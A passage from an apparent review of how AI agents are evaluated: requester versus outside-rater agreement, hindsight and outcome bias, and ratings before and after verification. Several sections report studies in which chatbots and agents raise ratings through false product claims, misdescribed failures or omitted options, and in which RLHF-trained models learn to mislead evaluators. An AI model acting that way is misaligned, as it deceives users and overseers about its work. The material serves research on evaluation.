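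The outsiders' verdicts matched the requester's 84% of the time on closed searches, 75% on open ones, and 79% overall. The majority vote of the five outsiders also matched 79% of the time. If mismatches had been independent and equally likely on every document, the majority would have matched about 93% of the time. The mismatches must therefore have clustered on particular documents, where hiring more outsiders wouldn't help.

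The requesters weren't unusual judges, though. Agreement among the outsiders was 0.526 on a version of kappa for groups, and including the requesters raised it slightly, to 0.545. People simply disagreed about some documents. One outsider accepted a page that lacked the film release dates the requester wanted, because it had a lot of other useful information.

Writing the description may also have changed how the requesters judged. In interviews, some said they had to decide whether to judge by what they had written or by what they wanted to know. A requester who judges by the description is applying a prior specification, and so will agree more often with outsiders who have only the description.

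### Why rankings can survive when labels don't

Researchers in this field have long known that relevance judges disagree, but most still use judges other than the requester. The main justification comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), which used collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST. In one experiment, each of 48 search topics had three independent sets of judgments, one from the topic's primary assessor and two from other assessors. There were 14 assessors in all, according to NIST. Voorhees ranked the competing search systems using different combinations of these judgments. The judges differed substantially about individual documents, but the rankings of the systems were very highly correlated.

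TREC's assessors wrote the topics themselves, so in a sense Voorhees was comparing gold judges with outsiders. But as Wakeling and colleagues point out, a topic written for an evaluation may not reflect anything its writer wants to know. The outsiders also had a short description of each topic, which gave them a little more information than a bare query would.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise on a newer TREC collection, using 43 short queries from Bing's search logs, with no descriptions. Eight academics rejudged the documents, two per query, on the original four-grade scale. Agreement was very low. For a query about the types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) caused by cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined the searcher as a worried sibling and the other as a reader with medical knowledge,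 and their grades agreed little better than chance. Only the anonymous Bing user who typed the query could say which of them was right.

The rankings still mostly agreed. Parry and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.897. This is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. None of the judges had typed the queries, so this is evidence that one outsider can replace another in ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether an outsider can replace the requester.

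A small example shows how rankings can stay the same despite so much disagreement. Suppose three agents each make 100 bookings, and the requesters would accept 60 of agent A's, 50 of B's and 40 of C's. An outside rater accepts 90% of the bookings the requesters would accept. The rater also accepts half of those the requesters would reject, because the rater can't see what is wrong with them.

| Agent | Requesters accept | Outside rater accepts | Bookings on which they disagree |
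|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 + 20 = 74 | 26 |
| B | 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 36 + 30 = 66 | 34 |

The rater disagrees with the requesters about 30% of the time and still puts the agents in the right order. In general, let p be the requesters' acceptance rate, s the share of acceptable work that the rater passes, and f the share of unacceptable work that the rater passes. The rater's acceptance rate is then

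q = f + (s − f)p.

If s is greater than f and both are the same for every agent, q rises whenever p rises, so the order can't change.

The success rates themselves are badly wrong, however. A company that relied on the outside rater would believe that agent C satisfies 66% of its customers, when it satisfies 40%. The company could calculate p from q if it knew s and f, but it can learn those only by asking some requesters. The gap between A and C also shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the company would need more than five times as many bookings to detect it reliably.

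Voorhees makes the same distinction for search in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. Absolute scores change when the assessor changes, and only comparisons between systems are meaningful. Parry and colleagues found that most systems' scores fell under the new judgments. They also treated the new annotators' grades as a search engine's ranking and scored it against the original judgments. The annotators scored only about 0.81 out of 1. The best current systems score 0.78 to 0.80, so they have little room to improve on this collection except by learning the original assessors' tastes.

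Even the order of the agents depends on s and f being the same for all of them. Suppose agent C's confirmation messages are so reassuring that the rater passes 80% of its unacceptable bookings. C then gets 36 + 48 = 84 acceptances and comes first. A milder version of this effect may be present in Parry and colleagues' data, where the systems that moved most in rank were built on large language models or trained to imitate them.

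The studies of search engines conflict less than they first appear to. In all five of Chouldechova and Mease's constructed comparisons, both owners and outsiders preferred the better list on average, and the groups differed mainly in that owners needed fewer judgments to reach that answer. Their judgments supported different decisions only in the sixth comparison, which tested a real product change.

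### Users and outside raters of language models

A search result is a list of documents, and most of what makes it good is visible in the list itself. With language models, the user may also care about the experience of getting the result, or what the result is like to work with afterwards.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) introduced HALIE, a framework that separates the user's first-person view from the third-party view of someone who sees only the output. They tested four models from the GPT-3 era, so the results don't describe current models. In one task, users corrected model-drafted summaries of news articles. They made the fewest edits to drafts from TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3, and rated it the most helpful. Outside raters found the summaries from TextBabbage, a much smaller model, the most accurate. They rated 89% of them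 consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage tended to copy long passages, which keeps a summary accurate but apparently makes for a poor draft.

The two groups answered different questions, though. Users rated how much the model had helped them over a session, and outsiders rated the accuracy, relevance and coherence of single summaries. If Lee and colleagues had asked the outsiders which draft they would rather edit, some of the disagreement might have disappeared. In another task, writing metaphors, users were most satisfied with TextDavinci and outsiders rated sentences written with a different model highest, but neither difference was statistically significant.

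Users also overrated the help they got. People solving crosswords found TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one, and on another they did worse with it. Anyone with the answer key can judge a crossword solution better than the person who filled in the grid.

A conversation meant to comfort someone has no answer key. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, studied 1,920 conversations between people and four chatbots. The people rated each conversation straight afterwards, and three outsiders later rated each transcript on the same scales. For individual conversations, the correlation between users' and outsiders' ratings was only 0.32. When GPT-4 rated the conversations with detailed instructions, the correlation with users' ratings was 0.58.

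The 0.32 doesn't prove that users knew something outsiders couldn't, because the outsiders hardly agreed with one another either. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.11 on a scale like kappa's, where 0 is chance. By the standard formula for unreliable measurements, the average of three such raters should correlate with anything at no more than about 0.5. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from being more consistent rather than from understanding users better. Both figures come from work done in 2023 and 2024 with chatbots that are now outdated, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would simulate a requester.

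Outsiders' rankings match users' best when the systems differ widely. Averaging by chatbot raised the outsiders' correlation with users to 0.97, but the correlation between the two rank orders was only 0.61, which could be chance with so few chatbots. The rankings were therefore not clearly as stable as those in search. Outsiders could tell that one chatbot differed from the rest but missed most of the finer distinctions that users had made.

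A more recent study, *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), found no difference between the two kinds of judge. English speakers recorded requests, such as a question for a pharmacist, which software translated into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about each translation, and a bilingual validator marked the answers and scored the translation. The original speakers, or senders, then rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it in real life.

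About a fifth of the senders had dropped out by then, so Attanasio and colleagues recruited replacements to do the rating. They collected 1,358 ratings from senders and 380 from people who had not made the recording. After adjustment for translation quality and other factors, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.009 points on a five-point scale (p = .873). Those figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.11 points, so a large average difference is unlikely.

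This result doesn't show that requesters are replaceable in general. The senders read from scripts that the researchers had given them, so they had no needs of their own that the scripts left out. Most of them presumably couldn't read the Portuguese any better than their replacements could, and both groups saw the same marks from the validator before giving their final ratings. Since neither group had much private knowledge, the result is about what one would expect.

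The comparison is also between averages. Either the sender or a replacement rated each translation, but not both, so the study can't show how often the two would have agreed about the same translation. Two judges could each accept half of an agent's work, and so have identical averages, without ever accepting the same piece.

### Where the requester is hard to replace

Part of the requester's advantage is information that they can pass on to another judge. If Ruth tells her colleague in finance that two people must be able to get home at night, he can reject the lodge as reliably as she can. Sharing information works best for closed tasks. In Wakeling and colleagues' study, outsiders were just as confident as the requester in judging documents about when the original Vienna State Opera house was completed. For a search on the causes of the 2008 recession, the requester gave every judgment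 the top confidence score of 7, while outsiders averaged 4.6. The recession question has many good answers, and which of them is useful depends on what the requester already knows.

Requesters find it harder to pass on the information when they don't know which parts matter. The Sheffield participants wrote 86 words about each search, and outsiders still differed from them on about a fifth of the documents. An agent that can read someone's email and calendar will make the problem worse, because it can tailor its work to details that an outside rater never sees. Chouldechova and Mease expected the same problem with personalised search, and thought that outsiders' judgments might become useless for many experiments. They didn't test this, but it is hard to see how a stranger could judge whether an agent has picked the right eight people for a dinner.

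For some tasks, the requester's reaction is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Whether a draft is easy to work from depends on who has to finish it, and whether a chatbot was comforting depends on who needed comfort. A well-informed outsider can predict these reactions, but the evaluator still needs some real ones to check the predictions.

Requesters have much less of an advantage on matters of fact, and they also make mistakes. The senders in *OUVIA* had to rely on a bilingual stranger to find out whether the translation had kept their meaning. Ruth's colleague in finance can probably judge the lodge's cancellation terms better than she can, but he could only guess whether she wants to spend two days among pine trees.

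## How does knowing the result distort the requester's judgment?

Ruth knows better than her colleague what she wanted from the offsite. But if someone asks her about the booking a week after the trip, she also knows how the trip went, and that can change her opinion of a choice the agent made weeks earlier.

Suppose Ruth accepted the lodge in the hills. Before booking, the agent had read that storms close the only road during about one in twenty two-day stays at that time of year. It took the risk because the lodge was quiet and had a good meeting room. The weather might be fine and the team might come home pleased, or a storm might close the road on Wednesday and force eight people to stay an extra night. The agent made the same choice on the same information in both cases, so only the weather could lead Ruth to think it chose better in the first.

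Knowing the result can distort the requester's judgment in two ways, which Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. With hindsight bias, she misjudges the odds. After a storm closes the road, she thinks the closure was always likely, or that she had expected it. With outcome bias, she can accept that the risk was one in twenty and still think worse of the agent for taking it, because the storm came. Both biases lead people to judge earlier conduct more harshly after an accident, as *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* warns in the case of jurors.

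Ruth can also learn something from the storm. Suppose she had no figure for the road and thought the risk was equally likely to be 5% or 20%, which averages 12.5%. A storm is four times as likely if the risk is 20%, so her estimate should rise to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, hold that such knowledge is useful for current actions and future plans, and that the error is applying it to people who didn't have it. Ruth should use the 17% when she plans next year's offsite, but she can't fairly blame the agent for not using it this year.

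### What people think they would have predicted

In the founding experiments on hindsight, from 1975, Fischhoff gave people a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted 2003). One account described the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some readers estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Others read the same account with a final sentence that told them which outcome had happened, and for most of them this sentence was false.

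Readers who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Readers told that the Gurkas had won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the outcome. Across the study, the estimate for the reported outcome rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, as they do when a probability rises from 25% to 40%.

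Knowing the outcome also affected which facts readers thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those who didn't know the outcome. After the storm, Ruth might similarly decide that the line about road closures was the most important one on the lodge's website.

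In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. The average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. The third experiment is the most relevant to judging an agent, because Ruth has to judge what someone else could have expected with less information than she has now.

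Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

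Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. If estimates follow a bell curve, a person who knows the result will give a higher estimate than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called this small, and warned that almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects.

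*FORRT's Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 people and a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an exploratory analysis combining all the comparisons gave a d of only 0.12. The other failure, Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so it is probably an earlier account of the same data. One success and one failure are not enough to overturn the meta-analyses, but the bias is evidently modest and doesn't always appear when people read about events that don't affect them.

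### Blaming the decision for its result

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey made sure that judges knew everything the decision-maker knew. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

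The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count in their ratings. Seven said no, but still rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good. Four of the eight mistakenly believed that they had ignored the outcomes.

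Baron and Hershey's last experiment is the closest to delegation. They asked 111 students in Baron's own course on decision-making to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. The other student chose each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 people became more willing to let this student choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The remaining 67 didn't change their answers.

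In some cases they lost trust in the better decision-maker. After drawing from the unknown deck, a student has a reason to switch to the ordinary one if the card is black and to stay if it is red. The imaginary students always switched, so among those who began with the unknown deck, the losers had chosen more sensibly than the winners.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online. They registered their plan in advance and showed each person only one outcome.

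| Who decided to operate | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are much larger than the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single story. People also penalised failure more when the physician had decided for the patient than when the patient had decided for himself. If the same holds for AI agents, which also choose for someone else, an unlucky agent will get a lower rating than Ruth would have got for booking the lodge herself.

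Only 44 of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said that outcomes should not count. They showed the bias too, with a d of 0.64, although that figure is uncertain because the group was so small (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, a view quite different from that of Baron and Hershey's students. Ruth may well agree with the majority. An evaluator who wants her opinion of the decision alone would then have to persuade her that the weather is irrelevant and also help her disregard it.

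### A flood, before and after

Legal experiments show that these errors can change a yes-or-no verdict. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people about paying for bridge tenders as a city's precaution against flooding. One group decided at a hearing before the winter whether the city should pay for them. Two other groups heard parallel evidence at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have paid. One of the trial groups also received instructions designed to counteract hindsight. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of those at the hearing wanted the precaution, compared with 56.9% across the two trial groups. An article in The Jury Expert describes a similar result from Hastie and colleagues (1999). Before a train crash, 33% of participants would have stopped a railway from operating, and after it, 67%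 called the railway negligent.

Hindsight bias of average size would probably not produce gaps this large. If people's opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.39 standard deviations would raise 24% to about 38%. The flood and railway results both correspond to a shift of about 0.88 standard deviations. Outcome bias could account for some of the rest, and so could the change of question, because deciding whether to spend public money differs from deciding whether somebody was negligent.

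### Why the result gets into the judgment

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels with somewhat different causes. The lowest is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"). People who can't remember an old estimate reconstruct it from what they know now, and a new fact strengthens the memories that fit it. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier guesses but also made better estimates for new objects. The distortion may therefore be partly a side effect of learning.

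The middle level is inevitability ("It had to happen"), which depends on having a good explanation. People tend to see a result as more predictable when they find a simple causal story for it, such as a storm in the hills with only one road out. A surprising result can also increase the bias, but only if people can explain it.

The highest level is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), where self-esteem matters more. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel in control of a failure tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew all along. A requester has some control but is also partly a bystander. Ruth wrote the request and accepted the booking, but the agent chose the lodge, so it is hard to predict which she would say. The division into levels is tentative, and Roese and Vohs call the evidence for it sparse.

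### Three questions to put to the requester

The people in these experiments judged historical events, physicians, gamblers, cities and railways, so what follows about AI agents is inference. People who can't ignore a result when judging a physician will probably also struggle to ignore one when judging software, but the size of the effect could easily differ.

After the trip, an evaluator could ask Ruth any of three questions about the lodge, and the weather should affect only one of her answers.

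| Question | Should the storm change her answer? | What is most likely to distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Did it do what you asked? | No | False memories of what she expected |
| Are you satisfied? | Yes | False memories of what she expected, and being reminded of her expectations |
| Was its choice reasonable given what it knew? | No | Exaggerated odds of a storm, and blame for bad luck |

Ruth can reread her message after the storm, which partly protects her answer to the first question. She has no such record of her unwritten requirements, so she may falsely remember having worried about the road, much as people misremembered their predictions about Nixon. She may then conclude that she had obviously wanted somewhere easy to leave, and that the agent should have known. Fischhoff and Beyth's study supports only the first step, because they asked people to recall probabilities, not requirements.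 A lucky trip could cause the opposite mistake. If Ruth had wanted somewhere closer, two delightful days might make her forget that, and the evaluator would never learn that the agent had missed a requirement.

Ruth can reasonably count the storm when she answers the second question, since an unplanned night away is a good reason to be dissatisfied. But the evaluator would be wrong to treat her answer as a grade for the agent's choice. Suppose two equally careful agents make 20 bookings each, and every booking has a 5% risk of a storm. There is a 69% chance that one agent will have more storms than the other, and that agent's requesters will probably be less satisfied. This luck averages out over thousands of bookings, but it can easily determine which agent looks better over 20.

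The third question is the best for judging the decision, but also the most exposed to both biases. Ruth has to imagine what the agent could have expected, as in Fischhoff's third experiment, and then avoid blaming it for the storm. Baron and Hershey's students couldn't avoid blaming decision-makers for bad luck, even when they knew the exact odds.

The storm is still fair evidence about the agent's decision if Ruth doesn't know what the agent knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can reasonably lower our opinion of a decision when we can't see the information behind it. Suppose one agent in ten is careless and books places with a 15% risk of a storm, while the others accept only 5%. After a storm, the chance that Ruth has a careless agent rises from 10% to 25%. After a dry trip, it falls only to about 9%, so good weather should barely improve her opinion of the agent. But if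 Ruth can see from the agent's log that it had found the correct figure of 5% and chosen the lodge on that basis, the storm gives her no reason to think less of its decision. Evaluators can often check such a log, whereas a human assistant might misremember or conceal what they knew.

### How well the remedies work

Asking people to disregard the result is easy but has little effect. Fischhoff's instruction cut the average shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2, and many people who received the special instructions in the flood trial were evidently still willing to blame the city. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation.

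Writing expectations down first should help more with memory than with the sense that the result was inevitable. If Ruth had noted before the trip that she didn't mind a long drive, she could check her later memory against the note. The note wouldn't stop her from thinking the storm was bound to happen, and it could only cover what she thought to write.

Stating expectations in advance might also make the requester harder to please. Ofir and Simonson, in *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience*, argue that asking customers to state their expectations can lower their later evaluations. They ran five field studies, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect*, in which supermarket customers stated their expectations on the way in and answered questions about the visit on the way out. Waiting until afterwards doesn't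 avoid the problem, as *There's No I in Expectations (2019)* reports that people are less likely to recommend an experience if they consider their expectations after having it. Satisfaction scores from requesters who wrote their expectations down are therefore not comparable with scores from those who didn't, and an evaluator who compares two agents should treat both groups of requesters alike.

Hiding the result is the most reliable way to keep it out of a judgment, because nobody has to disregard anything. Kamin and Rachlinski's hearing group did this by deciding before the flood. An evaluator could do the same by asking Ruth, when the booking arrives and before the team leaves, whether the choice was reasonable. She will already have seen the lodge, so this hides only the weather. After the trip, the evaluator would need someone else who has the log but doesn't know about the storm, and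 that person may not know what Ruth cares about. Judging early also means missing faults that only show up later.

Considering alternatives can help a judge who already knows the result. In a study by Arkes and colleagues (1988), described by Roese and Vohs, physicians learned a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and then the correct one. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, but still showed some. The study tested hindsight bias, and a judge who estimates the odds correctly can still show outcome bias by blaming someone for bad luck. Sezer and colleagues (2016), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision. For Ruth, this might mean reading the agent's reasons for choosing the lodge before she rates the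 choice.

Asking for too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. People who struggle to think of ten other ways things might have gone may conclude from the difficulty that the actual result was inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three. An evaluator could ask Ruth for two ways a hotel in town might have gone wrong, such as a noisy wedding next door or half the team going back to the office.

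## What can the requester not yet see when the work is delivered?

If Ruth gives her verdict when the booking arrives, the weather can't affect it, but the verdict is partly a prediction. She can read the dates and the price, but she can't see whether the lodge has really reserved eight rooms, whether the meeting room is quiet, or whether the agent passed over a better place.

The agent can change that forecast without changing the booking. Suppose Ruth would give the booking 5 out of 5 if everything is in order and 1 if it isn't. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that everything is in order, a sensible rating at delivery is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A more confident message from the agent might raise her estimate to 95% and her rating to 4.8. The agent could also raise the rating by the same 0.6 points by doing the extra work of checking the rooms with the lodge.

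### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings rewards a system for making people too optimistic. They are discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people usually compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), people first see a simulation of what happened after the user acted on the advice, and then compare the outputs.

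The argument depends on separating what a person believes from what they do. Let s be the true state of the world (which features each television has, say), z the person's state of mind after talking to the system, and θ their preferences. EU(s, z, θ) is the total value the person can expect from then on, with later benefits discounted. Liang and colleagues define two averages of this quantity:

- The foresight value is the average of EU(s, z, θ) over the states the person thinks likely, given z.
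- The hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z, θ) over the states that a world model, meaning a model that predicts outcomes, thinks likely.

If a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a better television and the foresight value rises. The claim affects the hindsight value only through what the customer buys, so it can't raise that value unless it leads to a better purchase. This holds as long as the world model's input never includes what the chatbot told the customer.

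Most of the experiments took place in a simulated shop. Each customer needs one feature and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot has a table of all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the world model, and the chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small and now very old. A customer who buys nothing gets a true utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

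Llama-2-7B, trained on immediate feedback with one common algorithm, had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. At least 71% of its simulated customers must have bought something without the feature they needed, since every other outcome, including leaving without buying, scores zero or higher. When customers gave feedback only after learning whether their purchase had the feature they needed, training produced an average true utility of 0.18.

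Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, each of whom used one chatbot in one shopping scenario. They rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature, and everyone rated the service again.

| Training of the chatbot | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
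|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better.

But these people were not requesters in the full sense. The researchers told them what feature they needed, nobody paid for a television, and the median participant finished in about five minutes. The outcome they saw was also only a fact about the product. They didn't live with the television, so they couldn't discover, for example, that it was too big for the room. The experiment is good evidence for checking whether work meets a known requirement before rating it, but much weaker evidence on waiting to see whether the requirement was wise.

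### What a simulated outcome can miss

For their main results, Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with a much larger model than the one they were training. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, the average true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18. A less accurate simulator evidently did little harm here, but it only had to predict whether a product met a requirement. Predicting whether eight colleagues will plan well at a lodge is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

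They also argue that errors in the world model give the system no reason to mislead people, because the errors don't depend on what it tells them. This seems right, but the errors can still depend on what the system recommends. If the simulator overrates remote lodges, training will favour agents that book them. Such an agent could describe every lodge honestly and still make bad bookings.

A simulation can also be accurate but incomplete. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot, trained with simulated outcomes, said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The customer would then find that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. Revealing the features and prices of all three models would expose the problem, but a real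 requester rarely gets a full list of what the agent could have chosen.

The mathematics also uses one fixed θ, so it covers a system that misleads Ruth about the lodge but not one that changes what she wants, which was Carroll and colleagues' worry about Alice's assistant.

### Conversations that felt successful

Immediate satisfaction is a poor guide to success when the requester cannot see the result that matters. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied agents that handle customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customers. A largely automatic check of the final database determined whether the agent had done what the customer wanted. Three people, who did not know whether the agent had succeeded, independently rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7, and an average of 5 or more counted as satisfied.

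| Panel's rating | Agent failed | Agent succeeded | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction did not distinguish the failures from the successes. Only 40 conversations were satisfying, so the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and a modest relationship could have gone undetected. There was no sign of one across the full range of ratings, though, where the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15 and not statistically significant.

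The software limited one of these agents to six steps. The agent never completed a task, yet the panel gave its conversations an average rating of 4.64, the second highest of twelve versions. Each version had only about a dozen rated conversations, so the exact order means little, but nothing in the conversations seems to have put the raters off.

The raters were outsiders who had ordered nothing and saw only the visible messages in simulated conversations. They were instructed to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". Raters who follow that instruction may well give a high rating to an agent they suspect has failed. The result therefore doesn't show that 57.5% of satisfied customers have been let down, or even that customers can't tell when an agent has failed them.

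A real customer would still have trouble spotting the error in some of these cases. In one, the customer asks the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck shirt. The agent reports that both changes are complete, but it has left a pending order unchanged. The panel gave this conversation 5.5. A customer who remembered every order might have noticed, but most would probably find out when the wrong shirt arrived.

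Bodhwani and colleagues also used a language model as a judge and gave it the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions. They told it to put company policy and the resolution of the task ahead of politeness. They compared judges by the chance that a successful conversation scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. The panel scored 0.44. On a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, the informed judge scored 0.73, and a model playing an ordinary shopper, which saw only the visible messages, scored 0.49. In that set, 40.2% of all conversations had failed, compared with 20.0% of those the informed judge accepted.

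Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the judge's ability. The evidence probably does matter, but the informed judge also had different instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The judge was much less useful on the panel's own sample. Of the 63 conversations it accepted, 30 had failed, and it gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

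### Before and after looking at the website

Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of evidence, because the simulated requesters in *PersonaCUABench* rate action tasks (those that change something on a website) twice. They give the first rating at delivery, when they see the agent's final message and the open browser tabs, and the second after seeing what changed.

Among failed runs on these action tasks, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 out of 5 at delivery to 2.39 after verification. The simulated requesters thought the agent had done the task in 56% of failed runs at delivery and 27% after verification. They also rated successful runs above failed ones more reliably, with the chance that a successful run had a higher rating than a failed one rising from 0.62 to 0.76. Li and colleagues collected second ratings only for tasks that alter a site, so the earlier and later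 figures may not cover exactly the same runs.

To explain the ratings, they examined 343 action runs that scored lower than the same model had on the original, fully specified request.

| Why the run lost points | Runs | Rating at delivery | Rating after verification | Judged done at delivery | Judged done after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped where the requester had asked it to | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
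| Other failure, described inaccurately | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 | 55% | 33% |
| Other failure, described accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 | 41% | 24% |

At delivery, agents that misdescribed a failure got ratings 0.34 points higher than agents that described it accurately, and after verification the gap was still 0.32 points. The inaccurate agents may have got further with the task before failing. The simulated requester may also have continued to believe some of their account after seeing the evidence against it.

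Ratings fell most for agents that had done as they were told. Some requesters had asked for a draft or a chance to review the work, so the agent stopped before submitting. But the simulated requester also had the original instruction, which called for a finished submission. When it was shown that nothing on the site had changed, it usually judged that the agent had failed. Li and colleagues therefore treat the rating at delivery as the better measure of whether the agent served the requester in these cases.

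GPT-5.6-terra played all the requesters, and real people might react differently. When two people rated a selection of the same outputs, they gave the same score as the simulated requester about 37% of the time at delivery and 32% to 36% after verification. They came within one point on nearly 80% of outputs at delivery, but on only 65% after verification. These people were outside raters themselves, so their disagreement doesn't prove the simulated requester wrong, but it does make the size of the fall uncertain.

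### Training on immediate approval

A developer who uses ratings given at delivery only to compare agents may pick the wrong one. Training on those ratings is riskier, because it can produce agents that exploit whatever the raters can't see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early demonstration of this with real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

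After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their output, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. In question answering, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

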